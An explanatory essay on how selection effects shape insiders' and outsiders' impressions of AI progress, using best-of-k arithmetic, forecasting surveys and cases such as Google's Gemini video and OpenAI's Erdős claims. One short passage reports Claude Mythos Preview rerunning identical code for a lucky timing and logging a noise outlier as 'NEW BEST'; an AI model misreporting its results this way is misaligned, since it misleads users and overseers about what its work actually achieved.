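# Selection effects in insiders' impressions of how fast AI capabilities are advancing

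## How people inside and outside AI companies learn what models can do

A selection effect is an error caused by seeing cases that are not a fair sample of all cases. A hospital doctor who judged a country's health by the patients on the ward would think it worse than it is. The idea bears on a dispute about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. Researchers and executives at AI companies work with models that the public sees months later or never, and some of them expect much faster progress than most people outside do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, that leaders at some of the companies expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years. AGI is roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.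 AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2047. Different definitions and dates explain some of that gap, and differences in what each group sees may explain some of the rest.

Here, an insider is anyone who sees a company's models or results before the public does. This includes the company's researchers and executives, customers with early access, and outside evaluators who work within the company. Many academic researchers are not insiders, since they use the same models as everyone else.

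### From training run to public release

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in a *System Card* (2026). During training, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and keep variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The company decides who can use these. Almost all the published results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, so outsiders learn about the other versions only where Anthropic chose to describe them.

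Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic ran a 24-hour safety review before giving staff at large access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Employees then formed impressions by using the model in their own work and reading what colleagues wrote about it on internal Slack channels. Those impressions varied with the tasks they gave it and how closely they worked with it. Testers who gave it tasks lasting many hours said they could "set and forget" for the first time, while some who worked with it step by step found it too slow and got less out of it.

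The examples that staff share also tend to be the impressive ones. In the first weeks, several claims circulated at Anthropic that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings are limited evidence that staff overrated the model in general because, as Anthropic notes, it checked only positive claims and so would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Excitement was also far from universal. Of 18 staff who answered a survey, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the tools around it.

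Outside testers are the next to learn what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and the research group Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, and Anthropic gave an early snapshot to other partners. In one test, the model had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. People who see only the score don't learn that tight time limits held it down, or that the task was unusually easy to check, which suits AI systems.

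Outside testers often see little of a model's development. Until recently they commonly got the final version shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which does such testing itself. Companies have begun to widen this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive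 had pledged.

Customers with early access see a narrower range of a model's abilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Those partners could learn a great deal about how well the model finds software flaws but very little about how well it writes legal briefs, for example.

Most people first see a new model through its launch, which the company arranges. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a newer model in two versions. Chosen partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while the public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards that send most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but far more often for a biologist than for a novelist. The announcement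 gave some results as rates, such as protein designs that yielded strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets. Other results were single cases, such as a payments company's report of one software migration finished in a day instead of two months, or a video of the model completing a computer game. A single success shows that the model can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. The company also chose which comments from early customers to include, and openly presented them as "a selection of what they're seeing".

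After a model is released, anyone can test it, though only the public version. Epoch AI, for example, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own variant of the index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal tests to Epoch's public data, and warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Insiders and outsiders can therefore apply the same statistical method to different evidence.

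Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to sources interviewed by Mills (2026) for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the public learns what released systems can do at release or soon after, but it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what companies should tell outsiders about internal models, including how they relate to the public ones, how they score on a few relevant tests, how much computing power they use and roughly how many employees can use them. This information would let outsiders judge the pace of progress inside the companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps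 in AI Regulation* (2026) stresses that companies use internal systems to build their successors, so without this information outsiders lack evidence about the systems on which the next public models depend.

The gap between what people inside and outside AI companies know about models may widen. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who answered clearly expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant described a company training a large model, keeping it, and selling cheaper models that learn from its outputs. Others saw pressures toward openness from the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting.

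The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Anthropic staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company described it publicly, and the company never released that model to the public.

### Three kinds of selection, and two things that resemble them

Selection of evidence means filtering which outputs, tasks or models a person sees. A common form is best-of-k, which means showing the best of k attempts as if it were typical. For example, when a user at Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to speed up a piece of code, the model ended by running about 160 further experiments, rerunning identical code in search of a lucky timing. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but logged an outlier of 7.473 as "NEW BEST", so anyone who read only that entry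 would have believed in an improvement that did not exist.

Selection of people occurs when some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the field, stay in it or answer surveys about it. Sarma and colleagues list this as a weakness of expert surveys, which may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such a sample can mislead even if each respondent weighed the evidence fairly.

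Selection of statements occurs when people voice only some of their beliefs in public, reporters pass on only some of those, and people later remember only some of what was reported. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills about models that many employees thought too dangerous to release. An employee who found the newest model mildly disappointing had less reason to talk to a journalist, and their account would have made a less interesting story. The sources may be entirely right, but their number is weak evidence of how common their view is among colleagues.

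Wishful thinking and financial interest can both lead people to overstate AI progress, but for different reasons. A wishful thinker believes progress is fast because they would welcome it, while someone with a financial interest gains if others believe it. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so that forecasts and investment reinforce each other. Selection effects require neither motive, so an employee with no shares and no hopes for the technology would still overrate it if they saw only the best outputs. Financial interest can also operate without selection, since an investor with complete, unfiltered access could still exaggerate what the technology can do.

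Financial interest and filtered evidence also need different remedies. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, which addresses financial interest but not filtered evidence. To address that, evaluators need wider access. Insiders' fear also helps test the wishful-thinking explanation, since many of the employees in the Axios report believed the unreleased models were extremely powerful and plainly wished they were easier to control.

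### Level and rate

An observer can misjudge how capable models are now and still judge correctly how fast they are improving. Let L(t) be the true level of capability at time t, and b(t) the error in the observer's impression of it. The observer perceives L(t) + b(t), so the change they perceive between two dates is the true change plus the change in the error, which is zero if the error is constant.

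Suppose the true score on a test rises from 40 to 50 to 60 over two years, and an insider who sees flattering examples always thinks it is 15 points higher, at 55, 65 and 75. The insider overestimates the score each time but gets the yearly gain right. If the selection grows stronger, so that the error rises from 15 to 20 to 25, the insider perceives a gain of 15 points a year instead of ten. If it weakens, so that the error falls from 15 to 10 to 5, the insider perceives a gain of only five points a year, and underestimates the speed of progress while still overestimating the models. Even a constant error distorts the gain in percentage terms, since the true score rises by 50% over the two years and the insider's estimate rises by about 36%.

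Similarly, an outsider who sees every model the same number of months late will underestimate current capabilities but, if progress is steady, will get the rate of progress about right. A new employee who switches overnight from the public model to the internal one sees a jump in capabilities that comes from their change in access, and may mistake it for an acceleration in progress.

Even insiders with full access can't be sure how fast capabilities are advancing. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its internal capability index for earlier models and another for recent ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended, so progress had sped up in every case, but by an uncertain amount. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its score uncertain. Anthropic named the choice of tests as its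 greatest uncertainty and said that the set it routinely tracks "itself has a selection effect". It attributed the speedup to advances by human researchers, but acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public because the details were sensitive, so outsiders have to take the explanation largely on trust.

### The language of tests and forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models. It becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on one broad exam of academic knowledge rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, after which testers could no longer use it to distinguish the best models. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. METR designed its time horizon measure to avoid a fixed ceiling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the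 task takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

When benchmarks become too easy to measure a model's abilities, evaluators rely on judgement. Mythos Preview had passed nearly all the thresholds in Anthropic's automated research tests, so the company based its finding that the model could not replace its researchers mainly on daily experience of using it. It admitted that the basis for this finding was hard to make legible to others. Evidence of this kind is the most open to selection effects.

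A median forecast is the middle answer in a group. If seven people forecast that a milestone will be reached in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2035, and it would still be 2035 if the last person had answered 2500. But the median doesn't correct for who replies. If the two most sceptical forecasters don't reply, it moves to 2031, even though nobody has changed their mind.

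Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to forecasting AI decades ahead. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

"Elicitation" has two meanings in this literature. Expert elicitation is a structured survey that asks people for numerical forecasts. Capability elicitation is getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing power. In both, the result depends on the method. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median forecast of 2047 when asked about machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 when asked about the full automation of labour. On one of Anthropic's programming tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made code run 190 times faster with the standard software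 around the model and 427 times faster with an experimental set-up. The newer Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard software. Someone who had seen only the experimental result for Opus 4.6 and the standard result for Mythos Preview would have concluded that capabilities had declined.

### Three views of what insiders know

One view holds that insiders expect too much because the outputs they see and share are better than typical ones. Another holds that people who already expected fast progress were more likely to join the field, so their confidence is weak evidence of what they found there. A third holds that insiders are right sooner because they work with models the public hasn't seen yet. All three could be true of the same person. The views differ on whether the evidence inside a company is a fair sample, whether insiders' expectations came before the job, and whether public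 evidence later confirms them.

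## The case that chosen examples make insiders expect too much

Chosen examples can mislead a company's staff even when everyone is honest and careful. Suppose a thousand employees each try a new model on a few problems. Most get ordinary results and don't mention them. A few dozen get astonishing results and post them on an internal channel that everyone reads. By evening, each employee has seen a few ordinary results of their own and dozens of astonishing ones from colleagues. The posts are accurate, but together they make the model seem better than it was for most of the staff.

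Chosen examples may mislead insiders more than the public. Insiders can rerun a prompt as often as they like, and they know which prompts suit the model. They also know to discount a launch video, perhaps because they watched colleagues make it, but they are less wary of a post from a trusted colleague. New models are available before they have been systematically tested, so anecdotes are most of the evidence for the first few days. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fits this account, since reported major research contributions looked smaller once the company followed up. Staff also decide which work to give a model, so their impressions are selective even before anyone shares an example.

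The argument so far concerns how good models are now. It explains why insiders expect fast progress only if they also take a rare success as a sign that routine success is close. That inference is often reasonable, since models now reliably do many things they once did only rarely. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long it takes models to go from first succeeding at a task to doing it reliably, and whether people who mostly see first successes underestimate that time.

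### The arithmetic of the best attempt

Let p be the probability that a model succeeds at a task on one attempt, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten attempts, this gives:

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed |
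|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

When a model's true success rate rises from 2% to 20%, someone who sees only the best of ten attempts sees the rate rise from 18% to 89%, a gain of 71 points instead of 18. When the model then improves from 20% to 90%, a far bigger change for anyone who wants to use it, the same observer sees a rise of only 11 points. The best-of-ten rate climbs faster than the true rate until the true rate reaches about 23%, and more slowly after that. The observer can't see the improvement from 90% to 99% at all, though it may determine whether a business can leave a model unsupervised.

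Chosen examples therefore exaggerate early progress and hide later gains in reliability. An insider who relied on them would be too excited when a capability first appeared, and might complain that progress had stalled while the model was becoming reliable.

The exaggeration can also grow while the model stays the same. When a company opens a model to all its staff, the number of attempts jumps. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 18% of the time, but at least one of 100 succeeds 87% of the time. People also move on to harder tasks. Once a model writes a working web page every time, people stop posting them, and the examples in circulation show tasks it has only just begun to manage. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, an essay about the public rather than insiders, similarly argues that people pay attention to what surprises them, so their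 attention stays on the hardest things current models can do. The reasoning holds regardless of who wrote it, though the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against machine-written posts.

The formula assumes that each retry is independent of the others. Suppose a model always solves a fifth of tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but ten attempts at a random task produce a success only 20% of the time, because retrying never helps. Choosing among tasks would still exaggerate the model's ability, since someone who tries ten different tasks and shows the best result will have a success to show 89% of the time.

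### How far a chosen success should change someone's mind

Suppose an employee thinks a model is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% success rate on some task. A success on one random attempt is four times as probable at the higher rate, so the employee should now put the chance of the higher rate at 80%. But if the success was the best of ten attempts, it is much weaker evidence. A model with the higher rate almost always succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and a model with the lower rate does so 89% of the time. Seeing a success is therefore only about 1.1 times as probable at the higher rate, and the employee should move only from 50% to 53%. The employee would need about 12 such examples, each from a different batch of ten, to have as much evidence as a single random success provides.

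An employee who treats a success chosen for posting as a random result becomes far too confident in the higher success rate. Ten failures in a row would have favoured the lower rate by about a million to one, but employees don't post such failures.

Chosen examples are much better evidence of whether a model can do a task at all than of how often it succeeds. The best of ten attempts is about 90 times as likely to be a success if the model's success rate is 20% than if it is 0.1%. An insider who sees a first success is therefore right to stop believing that models can't do the task, but has little reason to think that they usually succeed.

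### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video that appeared to show a person talking to an AI that watched through a camera. The AI named a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent hand gestures, followed a ball under three moving cups, and seemed to invent a geography game when shown a map.

Google had in fact given the model still images and typed prompts, which a Google creative director described in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023). For rock, paper, scissors, the model got photographs of all three gestures together and the words "Hint: it's a game." For the cup game, it got written instructions and two worked examples of how to update the ball's position. Chen also wrote that the model sometimes got the cup game wrong, including when two empty cups were swapped. For the geography game, the prompt described the rules and gave examples of a right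 and a wrong answer. According to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*, researchers had edited together the successful responses.

Google published Chen's account at the same time as the video. The video's description mentioned only that Google had sped up the responses. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* recounts that Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported the discrepancy and Google then confirmed it to reporters. Google maintained that the prompts and outputs were real. Robison's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023) reported that a Google vice president called the video "completely real" apart from some shortening.

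The video shows how persuasive chosen examples can be. The TechCrunch reporter who covered the story admitted having doubted that Google could ship a serious competitor, and doubting it less after watching. But the video is weak evidence that insiders mislead themselves, because the people who made it had seen the failures, and Chen described one of them in public. If anything, the episode suggests that staff close to a demonstration know its limits better than the audience does, while colleagues elsewhere in the company may see only the finished video.

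The gap between the video and reality closed in about a year. In December 2024, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users talk with a model about live video from their phone cameras. Someone who took the Gemini video at face value was wrong about what models could do in 2023, but would have had a fair idea of what they could do by the end of 2024.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Insiders both chose the examples and drew the conclusions in the Microsoft paper on GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had access to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about 150 pages of examples with commentary. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and drew a recognisable unicorn by writing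 code in a language meant for technical diagrams. The researchers concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of AGI.

GPT-4's training data might have included the standard benchmarks, so the researchers invented unusual tasks that were unlikely to be in it. They acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal. Readers couldn't tell how many prompts the team had tried for each one it printed. They also couldn't rerun the prompts on the same version of GPT-4, because OpenAI released a different one.

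One example bears directly on the rate of progress. The team asked the model for the unicorn three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining it, and printed three drawings of increasing quality. Three drawings are too few to distinguish improvement from luck. If quality varies randomly between attempts, three drawings from an unchanged model will come out in ascending order of quality one time in six.

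Nobody at Microsoft issued a correction, as there was no single false statement to correct. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders could not test the claims without access to the model and its training data. The paper itself contained some of the best counter-evidence. When the researchers measured GPT-4's success rate instead of picking examples, it got only 58% of sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right if it had to answer at once. It did far better when it wrote out its steps first, which later models learned to do without being asked.

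By 2026 models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Readers who expected rapid progress after reading *Sparks* made better predictions than those who dismissed it as publicity. Their success doesn't make the method sound, since the same 150 pages could have come from a model whose successors stalled. An insider can form an impression from a poor sample and still be right about the direction of progress.

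### The Erdős claim

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was a dramatic misrepresentation. He listed a problem as open if he personally didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

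Weil was passing on a colleague's highlights. Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, had written that he and a collaborator used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate but easy to misread. Weil called the problems unsolved and left out the thousands of queries. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an insider forming too high an opinion of a model from a chosen success, though misreading "open" contributed more to the error than omitting the number of queries. An outsider who knew the subject corrected the claim within about a day.

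GPT-5's search was useful because a large, scattered literature is hard for people to search, and a mathematician can check a paper once the model has found it. But finding papers was a much smaller achievement than solving the problems would have been.

Seven months later, an unreleased OpenAI model did produce a new result on a famous Erdős problem, disproving a conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented what the company called "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 such problems.

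Weil had therefore overstated what models could do in October 2025, but anyone who concluded from his post that they would soon solve such problems was right. Someone who remembered only the embarrassment might have dismissed the genuine results when they came. People picked out these three famous cases because the claims were striking, so they can't establish how long a real capability usually takes to follow an exaggerated example. In two of them, though, it took a year or less.

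### Humanity's First Exam

A fairly good model's best result from many attempts should look almost as good as an excellent model's. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested something very close to this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but keep the task equally hard.

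A question qualified only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it. The researchers then gave each original question to four people working without calculators or the internet, and kept its family of questions only if at least three answered correctly. They asked 18 models every question six times, again without tools.

From those six runs, they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in four tries, and on all four. A model that is right in five of six runs on a question has a single-try score of 83%. Any four of those six runs will include at least one right answer, but four drawn at random will all be right only a third of the time. For a family of four questions, the strictest score is the probability that all 16 answers, four per question, are right.

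The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. Some of the results for individual models show how much the best attempt conceals:

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 86% | 50% |
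| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 69% | 19% |

Anyone who saw only the best of 16 answers would think these four models equally good. They would miss the whole improvement from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, which raised the chance of getting an entire family right from one in two to about three in four. A user who ran the same kind of task every day would have noticed the improvement within a week.

Errors also came in clusters. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, but the top five models averaged 86%. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues traced roughly half of the shortfall in consistency to questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half to questions it got right on only some runs. Retrying can fix only the second kind of failure. Trying a variant of the question often helps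 with the first kind, because in most of the question families where the leading models made errors, they did so on only one of the four questions.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Objects partly hidden behind others repeatedly caused errors. Three years after the Gemini video, the best models could hold the sort of live conversation Google had staged, but vision was still their least reliable ability.

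The researchers started from failures that had spread on social media and wanted questions on which a wrong answer would look absurd, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. This is selection for the worst attempt instead of the best, and outsiders often see its results. A model that is right 97% of the time has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in ten attempts, and with millions of users, somebody will always have a ridiculous answer to post. Most of the 18 models came out after the team finished writing the questions, so the team didn't pick them to defeat those particular models, but the test still concentrates on known weak spots.

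Individual volunteers were right 91% of the time on the original questions in the final set, below the single-try scores of the best models. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer all four versions four times, so nobody knows how people would score on the strictest measure. The exam is good evidence that best-of-k scores hide large differences between models, but it can't show that models are less consistent than the people they might replace.

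### When one success is enough

A mathematician needs only one correct proof. If a model finds it on the fiftieth attempt and a computer can confirm that it is correct, the 49 failures waste only some electricity. At a success rate of 2%, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce at least one correct proof. When answers are easy to check, the best of many attempts is the capability that matters, so insiders are right to judge a model by its best work.

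The most impressive example is OpenAI's October 2026 release of results in mathematics. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced them, along with versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, and counts 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 that the model attempted, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as complete solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

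The 6% success rate still produced more than 200 complete solutions, including several to very important problems. Even if every failed attempt used as much computing power as a success, the total would be only about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro for each problem with a result. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, so much of the selection was among problems rather than among repeated attempts at the same one.

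The number of failures still matters to anyone trying to work out how fast models are improving. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse within weeks, and a harder or broader list of problems would explain the difference. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises on AI, asks companies to report how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI drew on that advice and published statistics on attempted problems with its October results, so readers can allow for the fact that the 372 successes are also chosen examples.

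The argument from easy checking also depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose a model produces a correct proof 2% of the time, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 49 of the wrong ones. Fewer than a third of the accepted proofs are correct. More attempts don't improve that share, because accepted wrong proofs increase in the same proportion as correct ones.

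Something like this happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the organisers found that publicly available models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems and thought that perhaps five of the answers were right, though its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without experts. The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way, against the rules of the challenge, and had not kept clear transcripts, so it was also hard to tell how much of the work was the model's.

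Lean removes most of this difficulty because it rejects any proof with a missing step. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the October results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three of the October proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and that nobody has already solved it. Weil's post was wrong on that last point, which proof checkers don't test.

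Much of the work inside AI companies is also fairly easy to check. Engineers can run tests on code and measure whether a change to a training method lowers a model's error rate. Insiders impressed by a model's best results on such work may therefore be right about how much it can speed up their own research. They expect too much if they assume the same speedup for tasks like giving legal advice or running a school, where checking the work can take as long as doing it and a failure may do harm before anyone notices.

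OpenAI reported that its newest internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other open problems within weeks. According to the company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the pace surprised its own mathematicians, which suggests that chosen examples had not badly inflated their expectations. This is only modest evidence, because a company gains from announcing that its model astonished its own experts. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and also found that most people had expected too little. Company leaders were the main exception. What they predicted for the next six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd considers this a small error, but at the upper end progress took three times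 as long as they had predicted.

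## The case that optimists are more likely to work in AI

In this debate, an optimist is someone who expects AI to advance quickly, whether they welcome or dread it. Even if all employees of an AI company saw a fair sample of what its models can do, they might still expect faster progress than other people do, because people who were already optimists were more likely to apply for the job.

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, argues that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other factors, such as their general optimism and their understanding of the history of technology. People who are hopeful about AI because of these other factors are more likely to enter the field. Within it, people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose AGI research. Experts will therefore forecast earlier dates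 than random members of the public would if they were equally well informed. The argument applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement, because temperament has less influence on calculations that others can check, but most AGI forecasts are based on judgement.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A thousand equally well-informed people forecast when AGI will arrive. Their forecasts form a bell curve centred on 2050, with about two-thirds of them within ten years of that date. If only the hundred people with the earliest forecasts become AI researchers, the researchers' median forecast is 2034 and everyone else's is 2051. Selection alone produces this gap, even though nobody has better information or has reasoned badly. It shifts the researchers' median by 16 years but everyone else's by only about one, because 900 of the original thousand are still in the second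 group.

This can mislead the public, who hear mostly from the hundred rather than from all thousand people. Of the forecasting surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers.

### The MIRI collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions came from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They found that 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and concluded that the experts' forecasts looked just like the non-experts'. If so, there was no difference between the two groups for self-selection to explain.

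Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but it doesn't affect their more general doubt about experts. People develop good judgement on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts AGI has had that kind of feedback.

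AI Impacts produced its own version of the collection, which it describes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey averages and statements that weren't really about general AI, added a few predictions, and ended up with 65. It then sorted the people into four groups and worked out the year from which each person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the results were:

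| Group | Number of predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers were thus 18 years more optimistic than other AI researchers, which is consistent with self-selection. But the table includes only 41 predictions, and the medians for futurists and for others are based on six each. AI Impacts sorted people quickly, using general knowledge and some online searching, and had not checked whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier. If an interviewer asked whether AI would exist by 2060 and someone agreed, their prediction was recorded as 2060 even if they expected AI much sooner.

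Most of these people chose to speak up, which also affects which forecasts the collection includes. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of ten authors who write books about the year 2050 and expect AI in ten different decades of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and those who expect it later may not, so the collection may contain only the early forecasts. Surveys of similar people gave dates up to about a decade later than the voluntary statements did.

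Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers two possible explanations besides self-selection for the gap between the two groups of researchers. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do, or they may be close enough to the work to know something that others have yet to learn. Grace tried to tell the three explanations apart by the shape of the forecasts. Overconfidence about one's own project might shorten every forecast by the same fraction, self-selection would leave only the early part of the AI researchers' range, and expertise might produce a narrower range. These patterns would look much alike on a graph, and all three roughly fit the data. Grace still finds it hard to imagine that self-selection plays no part, which seems right, because someone who is sure that AGI is a century away has little reason to spend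 a career on it.

Armstrong and Sotala found evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, in which researchers predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

When people made these predictions, AGI research was a small part of the field. The leading companies now pursue AGI openly, so the filter that once applied to a few specialists may apply to their whole research staff. But they now pay so well that they also attract people with no particular view about AGI, which should weaken the filter.

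### From "optimistic" to "wrong by decades"

AI Impacts concluded that public predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades", but its reasoning supports less than that. It treated the gaps between groups as an upper limit on the effect of self-selection, since other factors probably contribute to them, and then used that limit as an estimate. It also conceded that expertise was hard to rule out as an explanation and that the less optimistic groups were probably somewhat too pessimistic. If expertise explains most of the 18 years, self-selection may explain only two or three.

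The argument also compares experts' forecasts with those of equally informed people, not with when AGI actually arrives. If AGI arrives in 2036 in the invented example, the researchers' median is off by two years and everyone else's by 15. Selection gave the researchers no extra knowledge, but it happened to favor people who were nearly right, because the population as a whole expected AGI too late.

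Researchers also usually know more than the public, so their forecasts can be more accurate despite their bias. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and a typical member of the public expects it in 2070. Studying the field would move that person's forecast to 2045, but selection for optimism makes actual researchers' forecasts ten years earlier, at 2035. Researchers are then off by five years and the public by 30. A reader who added 20 years to the researchers' forecast to correct for their optimism would get 2055, which is off by 15 years.

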